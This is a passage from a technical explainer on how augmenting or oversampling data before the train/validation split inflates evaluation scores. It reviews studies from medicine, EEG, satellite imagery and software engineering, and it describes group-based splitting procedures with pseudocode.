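A leaky validation set can lead developers to choose the wrong model, because leakage raises some models' scores more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one bird classifier memorises its training files and gets 99% of related files and 78% of new photographs right, while another gets 90% and 82%. The second is better for new photographs. At a leakage rate of 99.8%, the first scores 99% and the second 90%, so the developer picks the wrong one. At a leakage rate of 8%, they score 79.7% and 82.6%, and the developer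 picks the right one. The order changes at a leakage rate of q = 4/13, or about 31%, where the first model's 9-point lead on related files cancels its 4-point deficit on new photographs.

The same reasoning applies to the settings that developers choose with a validation set, although the next two effects are inferred from that reasoning rather than measured directly. The first is late stopping. Developers often stop training when the validation error starts to rise, a sign that the model is memorising details that don't carry over to new cases. If the held-out files are copies of training files, those details do carry over to them, so the validation error may keep falling and lead the developer to train for too long.

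The bias can also mislead developers about augmentation itself. In the table of invented scores above, accuracy on new photographs was always 80%, yet the observed score rose from 80% to 98% as the number of copies grew. A developer comparing those rows would conclude that augmentation helped enormously and that more copies were better. If the developer instead kept the number of copies fixed and varied the strength of the alterations, the bias could favour weak alterations, because they leave copies closer to the versions of the same photograph in the training set.

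Barz and Denzler found that the six networks ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100 before and after the duplicates were replaced. On CIFAR-10 two networks swapped places, but their original error rates were 3.89% and 3.90%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Recht and colleagues also found few changes of rank on a new test set that they collected. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about datasets like the bird folder, because the leakage rates were low and all six of Barz and Denzler's networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so all of them could benefit from the duplicates. Barz and Denzler warn that duplicates may have kept smaller models from being published if those models generalised just as well but could not memorise, and a comparison of published networks would not include such models.

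In wider comparisons, the benefit varies with the type of model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) covers 2,047 datasets and includes an experiment that added duplicates of evaluation examples to the training data at a rate of 10%. The standardised effect on the score (the average inflation divided by its spread) was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each class, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can grow until each branch fits a single training example. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also warns that duplicates favour flexible models that rely on nearby examples or on trees.

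Differences of this kind can erase a model's lead. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model with a small neural network at predicting how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. Under a random split, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.599 for the linear model and 0.664 for the network. Under a split that kept similar peptides together, both correlations fell to about 0.51, with the linear model's slightly higher.

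Ordinary cross-validation also chose the wrong model in the Black Friday analysis, where Rabinowicz and Rosset compared three models for predicting new customers' purchases. The best model used only the product category, and the other two added facts about the customer, such as age, gender and occupation. Their corrected version of cross-validation selected the best model. Ordinary cross-validation probably failed because, with only 100 customers in the training data, a combination of such facts nearly identifies each customer and so lets a model reuse what it learned from that customer's other purchases. In one of Yuval and Rosset's simulations, which compared models with 2, 7 and 10 input variables, ordinary cross-validation ranked the three in the reverse of their true order.

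Random error can still put the wrong model first after the bias is removed. In one simulation by Rabinowicz and Rosset, where the bias was relatively small, the corrected and ordinary scores did equally well at picking the best model.

The evidence from medical images is more mixed. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) used 27,558 images of single blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Cells from one slide share staining, lighting and focus, so the slide acts much like a seed. Hou and colleagues trained eight networks under two protocols, one splitting the cells at random and the other keeping each slide's cells together.

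| Network | Accuracy, cells split at random (rank) | Accuracy, slides kept together (rank) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 97.58% (1) | 96.56% (2) | 1.02 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 97.37% (2) | 96.13% (4) | 1.24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 97.22% (3) | 96.75% (1) | 0.47 |
| MalariaNet | 97.06% (4) | 95.61% (7) | 1.45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.90% (5) | 96.51% (3) | 0.39 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 96.69% (6) | 95.83% (6) | 0.86 |
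| SingleStream | 96.28% (7) | 95.37% (8) | 0.91 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.15% (8) | 95.90% (5) | 0.25 |

The random split inflated all eight scores, and the ranking changed. MalariaNet, the network that Hou and colleagues designed, fell from fourth to seventh place, and ResNet-18 rose from last to fifth. But each score is an average over three random seeds, and under the stricter protocol the standard deviation across random seeds was 0.36 to 1.19 points. Many of the gaps between adjacent networks in the ranking are smaller than that. Hou and colleagues therefore rely on the fact that all eight scores changed in the same direction, though they acknowledge that the eight changes are not independent because all the networks used the same slides.

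The inflation was also larger without pretraining. When Hou and colleagues trained the networks from scratch instead of using versions pretrained on ImageNet, the inflation rose from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but only from 0.47 to 0.56 for EfficientNet-B0. A ranking based on the random split may therefore partly reflect which networks were pretrained.

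The measured benefits of smaller design decisions were even less reliable. Under the random split, each of four design choices in MalariaNet seemed to add between 0.37 and 0.78 points. When slides were kept together, the differences ranged from −0.08 to +0.24 points, well within the variation between random seeds. A developer who relied on the random split would have kept components with no measurable benefit.

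Hou and colleagues also blame leakage for the apparent success of a variant with a different final layer. After training on the randomly split cells, the variant beat the standard version by 7.0 points on images from another laboratory. After training with slides kept together, its lead was 1.8 points, with a variation of about 5.5 points between random seeds. Leakage is a less secure explanation here because the other laboratory's images shared no slides with either training set, so it could not have raised those scores directly. It might have affected them through the choice of when to stop training, but with three random seeds and so much variation, the change in the lead could also be chance.

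## How large the error has been when augmentation came before the split

Several groups have measured the error by running the same method twice, once with augmentation before the split and once with it after. The difference ranged from nothing to nearly the full gap between guessing and a perfect score. Most of these experiments report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

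### Preterm birth

The best-documented case concerns predicting preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. A public database holds one recording from each of 300 pregnancies, of which 262 ended at term and 38 ended early. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies that used the database. Eleven appeared to have oversampled the preterm recordings before splitting the data, and most of those reported near-perfect results.

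Vandewiele and colleagues first tried the procedure on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 points of five random numbers each and labelled a random 10% of them positive. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on the held-out points when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after, and 0.49 when they didn't use it. In the first case, if SMOTE balanced the classes fully, it added 8,000 positives to the original 1,000 to match the 9,000 negatives, so about eight in nine held-out positives were artificial points lying between two real ones.

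They then rebuilt the eleven published methods, filling in missing details as optimistically as they could, and tested each with ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows the six that had reported an AUC for all recordings. (ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more new points around the rare examples that are hardest to classify.)

| Classifier and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
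|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 | 0.495 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 | 0.438 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 | 0.575 |

Oversampling before the split raised these six scores by 0.36 to 0.49. With oversampling after the split, the AUCs of all eleven methods were between 0.47 and 0.62, so some did no better than guessing.

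*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave, objects that studies of this error mix the choice of when to oversample with the choice of what kind of correction to use. The last two columns of the table answer much of that objection for the preterm data. Done correctly, oversampling improved all eleven methods, but only by 0.02 to 0.11. For the random forest in the table, oversampling itself added 0.03, and doing it too early added another 0.49.

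The evidence that the original studies oversampled before splitting is less direct. Vandewiele and colleagues did not have the original code, so they inferred the order of the steps from the published descriptions and because they could approach the published scores only by oversampling first. The close match makes that inference convincing.

### Oversampling in other medical data

In the earliest of these experiments, *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, Blagus and Lusa varied the number of new examples. They generated data with ten variables that had no relation to the class, made 10% of the examples the rare class, and trained decision trees with two-fold cross-validation. The correct AUC was therefore 0.5. With 100 examples, sampling before cross-validation raised it by these amounts:

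| Method | New examples per rare original | Overestimate of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 1 | 0.11 |
| SMOTE | 2 | 0.18 |
| SMOTE | 5 | 0.29 |
| Repeating rare examples at random | about 9 exact copies | 0.40 |

The overestimate shrank as the dataset grew, and adding variables or folds increased it slightly.

Blagus and Lusa also analysed ten ordinary datasets and six prediction tasks based on gene activity in breast tumours. The largest error they singled out was in predicting whether a tumour would return. With five new SMOTE examples per original, the AUC was 0.91 when they oversampled first and 0.54 when they split the data first. In a small lung dataset, the overestimate was 0.23 with SMOTE and 0.14 with simple repetition. The overestimate was marginal in two very large datasets and in one where the task was very easy.

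In a hepatitis dataset, oversampling before cross-validation also made simply repeating rare-class examples look like the best way to handle the rare class, when the correct analysis showed that it was the worst. Randomly discarding examples of the common class gave much better predictions.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, repeated the comparison on 15 radiomics datasets of 51 to 922 cases each. Radiomics predicts diagnoses or outcomes from numerical features of medical scans. He applied seven resampling methods either before or after the split in five-fold cross-validation, repeated this 30 times, and compared the best model from each procedure. Resampling before the split inflated the AUC by up to 0.34 when the method created examples, but changed it by at most about 0.04 when the method only discarded them, which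 he did not consider significant.

The inflation grew with the imbalance between the classes. As a rule of thumb, Demircioğlu suggests an extra 0.10 of AUC for each one-unit increase in the ratio of common to rare cases, until the score approaches 1. He applied this to a study by Hinzpeter and colleagues that reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists cannot see. The study's ratio was about 2.3, and its description indicated oversampling before the split, so he estimated the true AUC at 0.65 to 0.70. He extrapolated this estimate from other datasets and did not reanalyse the study's own data.

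(Demircioğlu gives the bias in the preterm study as 3–10%, which would make it much smaller than his own. That range is the improvement that Vandewiele and colleagues attributed to correct oversampling. The bias they found was larger than his.)

He also checked 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned resampling or imbalance, and the descriptions in five of them strongly suggested the mistake. This is some evidence that most researchers in the field now get the order right, though the search was small and relied on what the papers reported.

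A score can fall after a correction because the corrected procedure trains a worse model, and cross-validation alone cannot rule this out. Strotzer, Wagner and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility with data from another hospital. They trained random forests to predict from brain scans which of five groups of cancer a metastasis had come from. They scored each model on held-out cases from the same sources as the training data, and then on 280 metastases from Stanford University that they never oversampled.

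| Oversampling | AUC on internal held-out cases | AUC on Stanford cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| SMOTE after the split | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SMOTE before the split | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Random repetition after the split | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Random repetition before the split | 0.97 | 0.61 |

Oversampling before the split raised the internal score by about 0.3 but did not change the external score. The models were equally poor at the real task, so the higher internal score came from the change to the internal test.

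### Windows cut from brain recordings

Cutting a recording into windows can have as large an effect as oversampling. Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*, recorded electrical brain activity in 77 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy people. They kept 60 seconds from each person and cut them into windows of 5 to 20 seconds, with either no overlap or 75% overlap. They trained two neural networks, EEGNet and CNN-13, under ten-fold cross-validation, either keeping all of a person's windows in the same fold or shuffling the windows across folds. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on patients and on healthy people.

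| Windows | EEGNet, people kept together | EEGNet, windows shuffled | CNN-13, people kept together | CNN-13, windows shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s (uncut) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 s | 79.8% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| 10 s | 79.9% | 97.8% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| 5 s | 78.7% | 98.1% | 74.2% | 79.6% |
| 10 s, 75% overlap | 78.1% | 99.9% | 80.3% | 83.6% |

The uncut recordings serve as a control because, with one window per person, the two procedures are the same, and the scores differed only by chance. With several windows per person, shuffling raised EEGNet's accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Most of that rise occurred even when the windows shared no readings, so the network must have relied on something more lasting in each person's recording.

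The two procedures used different scoring rules, however. When Lee and colleagues kept each person's windows together, they counted a person as correctly classified only if more than 60% of those windows were right. When they shuffled the windows, they scored each one separately. A vote across windows can raise a score by averaging out errors, but a 60% threshold can lower it, so the difference in rules could have widened or narrowed the gap. It is unlikely to explain a rise from about 80% to 99.9%, but it makes CNN-13's gaps of 3 to 7 points harder to interpret.

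### Blends of two people and edited programs

In the oversampling experiments, augmenting before the split put artificial examples into both the training set and the held-out set. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) kept them out of the held-out set in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, which used interviews with 180 people, 56 of whom had questionnaire scores indicating depression. The models combined what participants said with their facial behaviour, and some versions also used their voices.

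They set aside 20% of the participants for testing and augmented the rest with a version of mixup that blends data from one depressed and one non-depressed participant, then rounds the blended label to the nearer class. The correct version drew both participants in each blend from the training data. The deliberately leaky version drew them from all 180 participants and kept a blend for development if the first of the two was a training participant, even if the second was in the test set.

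Hamza-Cherif and Settouti scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's members that the model finds). Over five random seeds and four ways of combining the data, leakage added 27.0 to 32.9 points. It raised macro-F1 from 0.521 to 0.822 for the model that averaged separate predictions from text and facial behaviour.

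The rounding probably made the leak worse. A blend took the second parent's label whenever that parent had more than half the weight, and the distribution of weights favoured blends dominated by one person. Of the 250 candidates the program made, about 200 would have had a training participant as first parent. About 40 of those would have had a test participant as second parent, and the test participant would have dominated in about 20. The development data therefore contained roughly 20 near-copies of test participants, with the right labels. That is fewer than one for each of the 36 test participants, so near-copies alone may not explain the whole rise.

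Hamza-Cherif and Settouti acknowledge two other differences between the correct and leaky versions of their study. The correct version always trained on 250 blends, while the leaky one kept only those whose first parent was a training participant, so the sets differed in size. The leaky version also drew its internal validation set after the blends had joined the development data. That set determined when training stopped and what probability counted as a prediction of depression, so both choices could have favoured a model that memorised. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti therefore attribute the rise to the leaky procedure as a whole and do not claim to have isolated one cause.

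The effect was smaller in a software-engineering study of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although the program being tested has not changed. In *Assessing Data Augmentation-Induced Bias in Training and Testing of Machine Learning Models*, More and Bradbury (2025) trained a model to recognise five causes of flakiness. Other researchers had already made two altered versions of each test by changing details such as variable names and constants. More and Bradbury trained the model only on the originals, then compared its F1 scores on 74 new tests and on 717 altered versions of the training tests.

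| Cause of flakiness | New tests | Altered versions of training tests | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for another process | 61% | 69% | +8 |
| Unordered collections | 75% | 88% | +13 |
| Concurrency | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Time | 57% | 69% | +12 |
| Order in which tests run | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Average | 64% | 72% | +8 |

This design directly measures the gap between related and unrelated examples. A validation set containing only altered versions would overstate the score by the full 8 points, and a mixed set would overstate it by less. The figure is rough because three of the five categories had only seven to nine new tests, so a single answer could move a score by several points. The model reached only 72% on lightly edited versions of programs it had trained on, so it had evidently not memorised them well.

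### Small and null results

The most careful null result concerns satellite images. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) used 2,048 pairs of image patches, 16 from each of 128 larger scenes. Each pair showed one place on two dates, and a random forest classified whether more than 2% of the patch had changed. Kashyap and Wasu compared a random split, which scattered patches from the same scene across both sides of the split, with one that kept all of a scene's patches on the same side.

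Over five random seeds, the mean AUC was 0.916 for the random split and 0.899 for the grouped split. The random split scored 0.075 higher with one seed, but the grouped split scored 0.042 higher with another. A researcher who had tried only one of these seeds could have reported either a serious leak or no leak. Kashyap and Wasu therefore extended the comparison to 30 seeds. The means were then 0.913 for the random split and 0.903 for the grouped split, and the random split scored higher in 20 runs. The average difference was 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.022 across runs.

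They did not report a significance test, because all 30 runs divided the same 2,048 patches and so were not independent. Their result is compatible with a small inflation or none. It also comes from patches that share a scene, which are less alike than altered copies of one image. Still, the leakage rate under the random split was practically 100%, because each held-out patch shared its scene with 15 others and 70% of the data went into training. A high leakage rate therefore does not guarantee a large error.

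Exact duplicates had a modest effect in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, which covers six public and two artificial datasets. Copying 20% of the test examples into the training set, with their labels, raised the AUC by 0.015 on average. The AUC rose in seven of the eight datasets, by up to 0.048 in an artificial one with 150 variables. Four of the public datasets were so easy that the correct AUC was already above 0.98, which left almost no room for inflation.

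The same experiments included two steps that used the whole dataset before the split but created no examples. Rescaling the variables changed the average AUC by less than 0.001, and filling in missing values lowered it by about 0.001. Together with the results for random discarding, this suggests that a step done before the split causes large errors mainly when it creates relatives or uses the held-out labels.

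Averaging the large and small figures would not give a typical error. Several of the largest come from random data, from deliberately leaky procedures, or from a database that Vandewiele and colleagues chose because its published results looked implausible.

### What governs the size

The weaker the true signal in a task, the more the score can be inflated. The random data of Vandewiele and colleagues had no signal, and the AUC rose by 0.47. The preterm recordings had little signal, since the best single measurement reached an AUC of only 0.69. Blagus and Lusa found hardly any inflation on their easiest dataset. The actual inflation can be much smaller than the maximum, though. In the satellite task, the AUC could have risen by almost 0.10, but the random split raised it by about 0.01.

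The error tends to be larger when more new examples are made from each original. The clearest evidence is the simulation by Blagus and Lusa, where the error rose from 0.11 to 0.29 as the number of new examples per original grew from one to five. Demircioğlu's rule about imbalance probably describes the same effect. If common cases outnumber rare ones by r to 1, balancing the classes adds r − 1 new examples for each rare original, so increasing r by one adds one more new example per original. His slope of roughly 0.10 per new example is close to the first increases in the simulation.

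The formula for the leakage rate explains part of this pattern. If half the data is in training and each SMOTE example counts as the descendant of only one original, families of two, three and six have leakage rates of 50%, 75% and 97%. The overestimate grew somewhat faster than that. Several relatives in training may help a model more than a single relative does, and each SMOTE example has a second parent, which the calculation ignores.

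The effect of how close the copies are is harder to separate from the effect of how many there are. In the simulation, the exact copies that caused the largest error were also the most numerous. Strotzer and colleagues' comparison is fairer, because SMOTE and random repetition produced training and test sets of the same size. When oversampling was done too early, exact copies gave an internal AUC of 0.97 and SMOTE's in-between points gave 0.93. The two methods also differed by 0.02 when done correctly, so closeness accounts for little of the total error here. In the small lung dataset, SMOTE caused the larger error, perhaps because it made five new examples per original regardless of class balance. The two effects can't be separated in the brain recordings either, since overlapping windows are both closer to one another and more numerous.

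The score is inflated only if the model can also exploit training examples related to those in the validation set. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, duplicates raised the AUC by 0.026 for random forests and by 0.007 for logistic regression, a linear model. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compared six algorithms and found that naive Bayes gained least from duplicates and decision trees gained most. With duplicates at 10% or 30%, the other four ranked, from smallest gain to largest, logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests and nearest neighbours.

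A neural network's depth is a poor guide to how much shuffling the windows will inflate its accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe EEGNet as the shallower of their two networks, yet shuffling inflated its accuracy far more than CNN-13's. EEGNet was also better at diagnosis when each person's windows were kept together and did not overlap. It may have extracted more from each recording, including whatever identifies the person, while CNN-13 may have needed more data to learn either the diagnosis or the person's identity.

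Differences between classifiers may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of dataset size. Blagus and Lusa found that the error shrank in larger datasets, but in Demircioğlu's simulation it hardly depended on size, and Vandewiele and colleagues found a very large error with 10,000 points. Demircioğlu deliberately set his classifier to fit very small regions around individual training points, which it can do with any number of points. No one has tested this explanation by varying both dataset size and classifier in the same experiment.

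The size of the error may also depend on whether relatives share the right answer, though none of these studies tested this on its own. All the windows from one patient's brain recordings have the label "patient", so a network that recognises the person can give the diagnosis. Patches from one satellite scene can have different labels, because new buildings may appear in one patch and not in its neighbour, so recognising the scene helps much less. This would explain why the two random splits produced errors of about 20 points of accuracy for the brain recordings and 0.01 of AUC for the satellite patches, even though nearly every held-out example in both had relatives in training. Most forms of augmentation are like the brain recordings, because they copy the seed's label to every descendant.

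## Splitting by seed before generating anything

The errors in the preceding experiments mostly arose because researchers generated new examples before splitting the data. Splitting first prevents these errors, as long as the developer knows which original examples are related.

### The order of the steps

The first step is to remove duplicates. If the bird folder contains the same photograph under two file names, the two files look like separate originals and may end up on different sides of the split. The search for duplicates should ignore labels, because the same input may appear under two different labels, and a search for identical rows would miss that pair.

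Next, give each original a family identifier, a value that every example made from it will inherit. The thousand bird photographs each get their own, since each comes from a different occasion. If the photographer had taken bursts of ten, every photograph in a burst would need the same identifier, and for medical images the identifier should usually stand for the patient. (If nobody recorded which originals belong together, the developer has to group them by similarity instead.)

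Then divide the identifiers, rather than the files, between training and validation, and augment only the originals on the training side:

```
originals = remove_duplicates(originals)
for each x in originals:
    x.family = identifier of the photograph, patient or recording behind x

train_ids, val_ids = split(distinct family identifiers)
train = originals with family in train_ids
val   = originals with family in val_ids

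copies = augment(train)        # each copy inherits its parent's family
check that no family is in both (train + copies) and val

model = fit(train + copies)
score = evaluate(model, val)
```

An 80/20 split of the bird photographs puts 800 in training and 200 in validation. Four copies of each training photograph bring the training set to 4,000 images, and the 200 held-out originals stay as they are. The training set is as large as it was when the developer shuffled all 5,000 files, but the leakage rate falls from 99.8% to zero.

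Splitting by seed removes some variety from the training data. After the shuffle, nearly all of the 1,000 photographs had at least one version in training, and now only 800 do. Once the evaluation is over, the developer can train a final model on all the photographs and their copies, using the settings already chosen. The validation score comes from a model trained on slightly less data, so it will usually be a little too low for the final model, if anything.

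The check in the pseudocode is worth running even when the split seems right. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, studied a language-model agent that translates Oracle database code into PostgreSQL's dialect. They had configured a split by documentation family, to keep snippets from related documentation together, but their script never applied it. The split was therefore random, and 109 of the 136 families in the test set also occurred in training. The split still passed the project's leakage tests, because they compared only the identifiers of the Oracle snippets and of the pairs.

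### Repeating the steps inside each fold

In cross-validation, a training example in one round is a validation example in another, so generation has to happen inside the loop, and so does the training of any generator:

```
for train, val in group_folds(originals, by = family):
    generator = fit_generator(train)      # only if the method needs one
    new = generate(generator, train)
    model = fit(train + new)
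    record evaluate(model, val)
```

Ten folds therefore need ten generators, and a developer who can't afford that may prefer a single split.

The Python library scikit-learn has two splitters, GroupKFold and StratifiedGroupKFold, that never divide a group between the two sides of a split. According to the *StratifiedGroupKFold* documentation, GroupKFold is designed to put a similar number of groups in each fold, whereas StratifiedGroupKFold is designed to keep class proportions as similar across folds as the groups allow. Each group is held out exactly once, so there must be at least as many groups as folds.

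Some pipelines oversample only the training folds. *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, the guide to the Python library imbalanced-learn, warns against resampling the entire dataset before splitting it. The library's pipeline oversamples when it fits a model but not when it scores one. The R package collection tidymodels does the same by default. In its worked example, SMOTE raises the rare class in the training set from 20 examples to 180, to match the common class, while the held-out set keeps its 5 rare and 45 common examples.

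A developer may need both a resampling pipeline and a group splitter. The pipeline doesn't account for related samples that were already in the data, such as the rotated copies in LC25000, and the splitter doesn't prevent anyone from running SMOTE before the split.

If each descendant depends only on its recorded parents, the developer can generate once instead of in every fold, and then leave out the descendants of each fold's held-out originals. This doesn't work for SMOTE, which searches the whole rare class for neighbours, or for a generator trained on all the originals.

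Nushra, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation*, followed the full procedure on a small dataset that lists which of 172 symptoms go with each of 85 diseases. They removed 32 exact duplicates from 757 profiles, which left 725, with between 2 and 41 per disease. Some diseases had so few profiles that an ordinary random split could have left them out of the training or test set. They therefore held out about 15% of each disease's profiles for testing, with at least one profile per disease in each set. This gave 609 profiles for training and 116 for testing, and they repeated the split with ten random seeds.

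Nushra and colleagues augmented the data only after the split. Their program copies a training profile, keeping each recorded symptom with probability 0.90 and adding each absent one with probability 0.005. Fifty of these copies for each of the 85 diseases brought the training set to 609 + 85 × 50 = 4,859 rows. Each copy carries the identifier of its original profile, and the three inner folds used to choose settings are grouped by that identifier, so a profile and its copies are always in the same fold. Only real profiles were used for validation. For comparison, they tried SMOTEN, a version of SMOTE for categorical data, and ran it separately inside each inner training fold.

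Because the training and validation data shared no seeds, the researchers could measure what augmentation itself contributed. With augmentation, the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rose from 77.4% to 95.5%. A naive Bayes model gained 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Whether to augment or rebalance the validation set

In most cases the validation set should contain only originals, in their natural proportions. Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023), in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, tested the alternatives most fully. They used 11,759 microscope images from 90 slides of bladder tissue, each showing either cancer or inflammation. To augment an image, they made eight versions of it by flipping it and rotating it in 90-degree steps. They used four neural networks and five-fold cross-validation to compare eleven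 procedures that differed in which parts of the data they augmented and whether they did so before or after the split.

Augmenting all the images before setting aside the test set gave accuracies of up to 99.38%. When Ameen and colleagues set the test images aside first, the best accuracy on an augmented test set was 97.15%. Judging by these two best results, leakage lowered the measured error rate by more than three quarters, from 2.85% to 0.62%.

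Among the procedures that kept the test set separate, Ameen and colleagues got the best results, by a small margin, when they augmented the remaining images before dividing them into training and validation sets. This order leaks information between those two sets, and validation accuracy was much higher than test accuracy. Training also took longer than when they split first and augmented both parts. The sets were the same size in both cases, so leakage probably delayed the point at which training stopped. The final models were still no worse, and Ameen and colleagues recommend the procedure. They argue that a leaky validation set can still be used to decide when to stop training, because training stops when validation accuracy levels off, however high it is.

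They attribute the small advantage of augmenting before splitting to the variety that validation images added to the training set, which is plausible. With eight versions of each image and three quarters of the files in training, practically every original outside the test set had a version in the training set, whereas splitting first leaves out a quarter of those originals. But a developer can get the same variety and keep the validation set independent by splitting first, choosing the settings and length of training, and then retraining on both sets together. The recommended procedure is also safe only with a separate test set, because its validation accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new images.

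Ameen and colleagues recommend augmenting the test set too, because this narrows the confidence intervals and, in their view, makes the estimate more realistic. The first reason is mistaken, because eight versions of one image are not eight independent cases. An interval calculated as if they were shrinks by a factor of almost three (the square root of eight), even though no new tissue was sampled.

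The second reason rests on how the networks scored on original and augmented test images. Networks trained on augmented images scored about the same on both, but networks trained without augmentation scored clearly lower on the augmented ones. It is not obvious why, since tissue on a slide has no right way up. One possible explanation is that Ameen and colleagues split the data by image and not by slide. With about 130 images per slide, nearly every test image had neighbours from its own slide in the training set, photographed in the same orientation, and turning the test image would make it less like them. If so, even the 97.15% measures accuracy on new images from familiar slides, and accuracy on new patients could be lower.

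Altered examples belong in a validation set when the developer wants to study the alteration itself. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, examined whether safety filters for image generators treat English dialects equally. They had 4,616 prompts in standard American English, each with paraphrases in five dialects. When they retrained a filter, they split the data 9:1 by base prompt, so all six versions of a prompt fell on the same side. The held-out part contains the dialect prompts the study needs, but no version of any prompt the filter was trained on. It amounts to about 460 independent prompts, although it has six times as many rows.

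Rebalancing a validation set is harder to justify, and Ameen and colleagues report a case that shows why. Zeng and Zhang wanted to detect breast cancer in small patches of tissue images. To balance the classes, they added rotated copies of 60,000 cancerous patches, then split the result into training, validation and test sets. They also kept 34,128 unaltered patches from 30 other patients as a second test set. Balanced accuracy was nearly the same on both tests, at 85.3% and 84.6%, but the F1 score fell from 86.4% to 77.1%, a drop that could be mistaken for leakage.

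Class balance can explain most of the fall in F1. The copies raised the share of cancerous patches in the first test to about half, compared with 28% in the original data. When the positive class is rarer, false alarms make up more of the positive predictions, so precision falls even if the model recognises each class as well as before. Suppose the 30 patients had the same 28% share and the model got 85% of each class right in both tests. Its F1 would be about 85% on the first and 76% on the second, without any leakage. Ameen and colleagues also link the larger fall in F1 to augmenting only the positive class. The case is therefore weak evidence about leakage, but it shows how far the score on a rebalanced test set can be from the score to expect in use.

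### Descendants with two parents

A developer who splits first can ignore how many parents each descendant has, because all the parents come from the training side. The number of parents matters when the descendants already exist, either because someone else made them or because regenerating them for every fold would take too much compute.

Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, dealt with this by recording the parents and filtering. They collected 170 real pairs of Java methods, each consisting of a method that could crash and its repaired version. A language model then wrote 4,275 new pairs, with one or two of the real pairs in its prompt as examples. To test models on the real pairs, Eslamloo and Roy used what they call a leave-seeds-out protocol:

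1. Divide the bugs behind the real pairs into five folds. The 170 pairs come from 161 bugs, and pairs from the same bug stay together.
2. Hold out the real pairs in one fold.
3. Remove every synthetic pair that had a held-out bug among its examples, even if its other example came from a different fold.
4. Train on the remaining synthetic pairs, test on the held-out real ones, and repeat for the other folds.

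The real bugs came from four collections that name them differently, so Eslamloo and Roy matched their identifiers using a checked table. Their program stops with an error if a name is not in the table. A looser match could have let descendants of held-out bugs through unnoticed.

The filter made a large difference to how well models could tell from a single method whether it was the faulty or the repaired version. Under the protocol, seven kinds of model reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.61, with the random forest at 0.57. Without the filter, the random forest reached 0.83. The smaller training set doesn't explain the gap, because the random forest still reached 0.81 without the filter when trained on only 2,720 pairs. Copying doesn't explain it either, because no synthetic method reproduced a real one, and even the closest match shared less than half of its five-token sequences with the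 original.

In exchange, the developer loses training data. If a fraction h of the seeds is held out and each descendant has m parents picked at random, the share that survives is about

(1 − h)^m

With a fifth of the seeds held out, 80% of descendants with one parent remain, and 64% of those with two. RXSynth has 1,118 one-parent pairs and 3,157 two-parent pairs, so about 2,900 should remain. The actual number was between 2,609 and 3,355, depending on the fold. With eight parents, as in the prompts of Self-Instruct, only 17% would remain, and fewer if the developer also traces the ancestors of model-written parents. For methods like that, the only practical choice is to split before generating.

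### Templates and phrases as seeds

When a program assembles texts from parts, those parts are the seeds. A document may combine an opening, a body, a closing, several set phrases and the name of an organisation, and each part also appears in many other documents. If documents that shared any part had to stay together, a few thousand documents built from a few dozen openings and closings would almost certainly form one group that could not be divided between training and validation.

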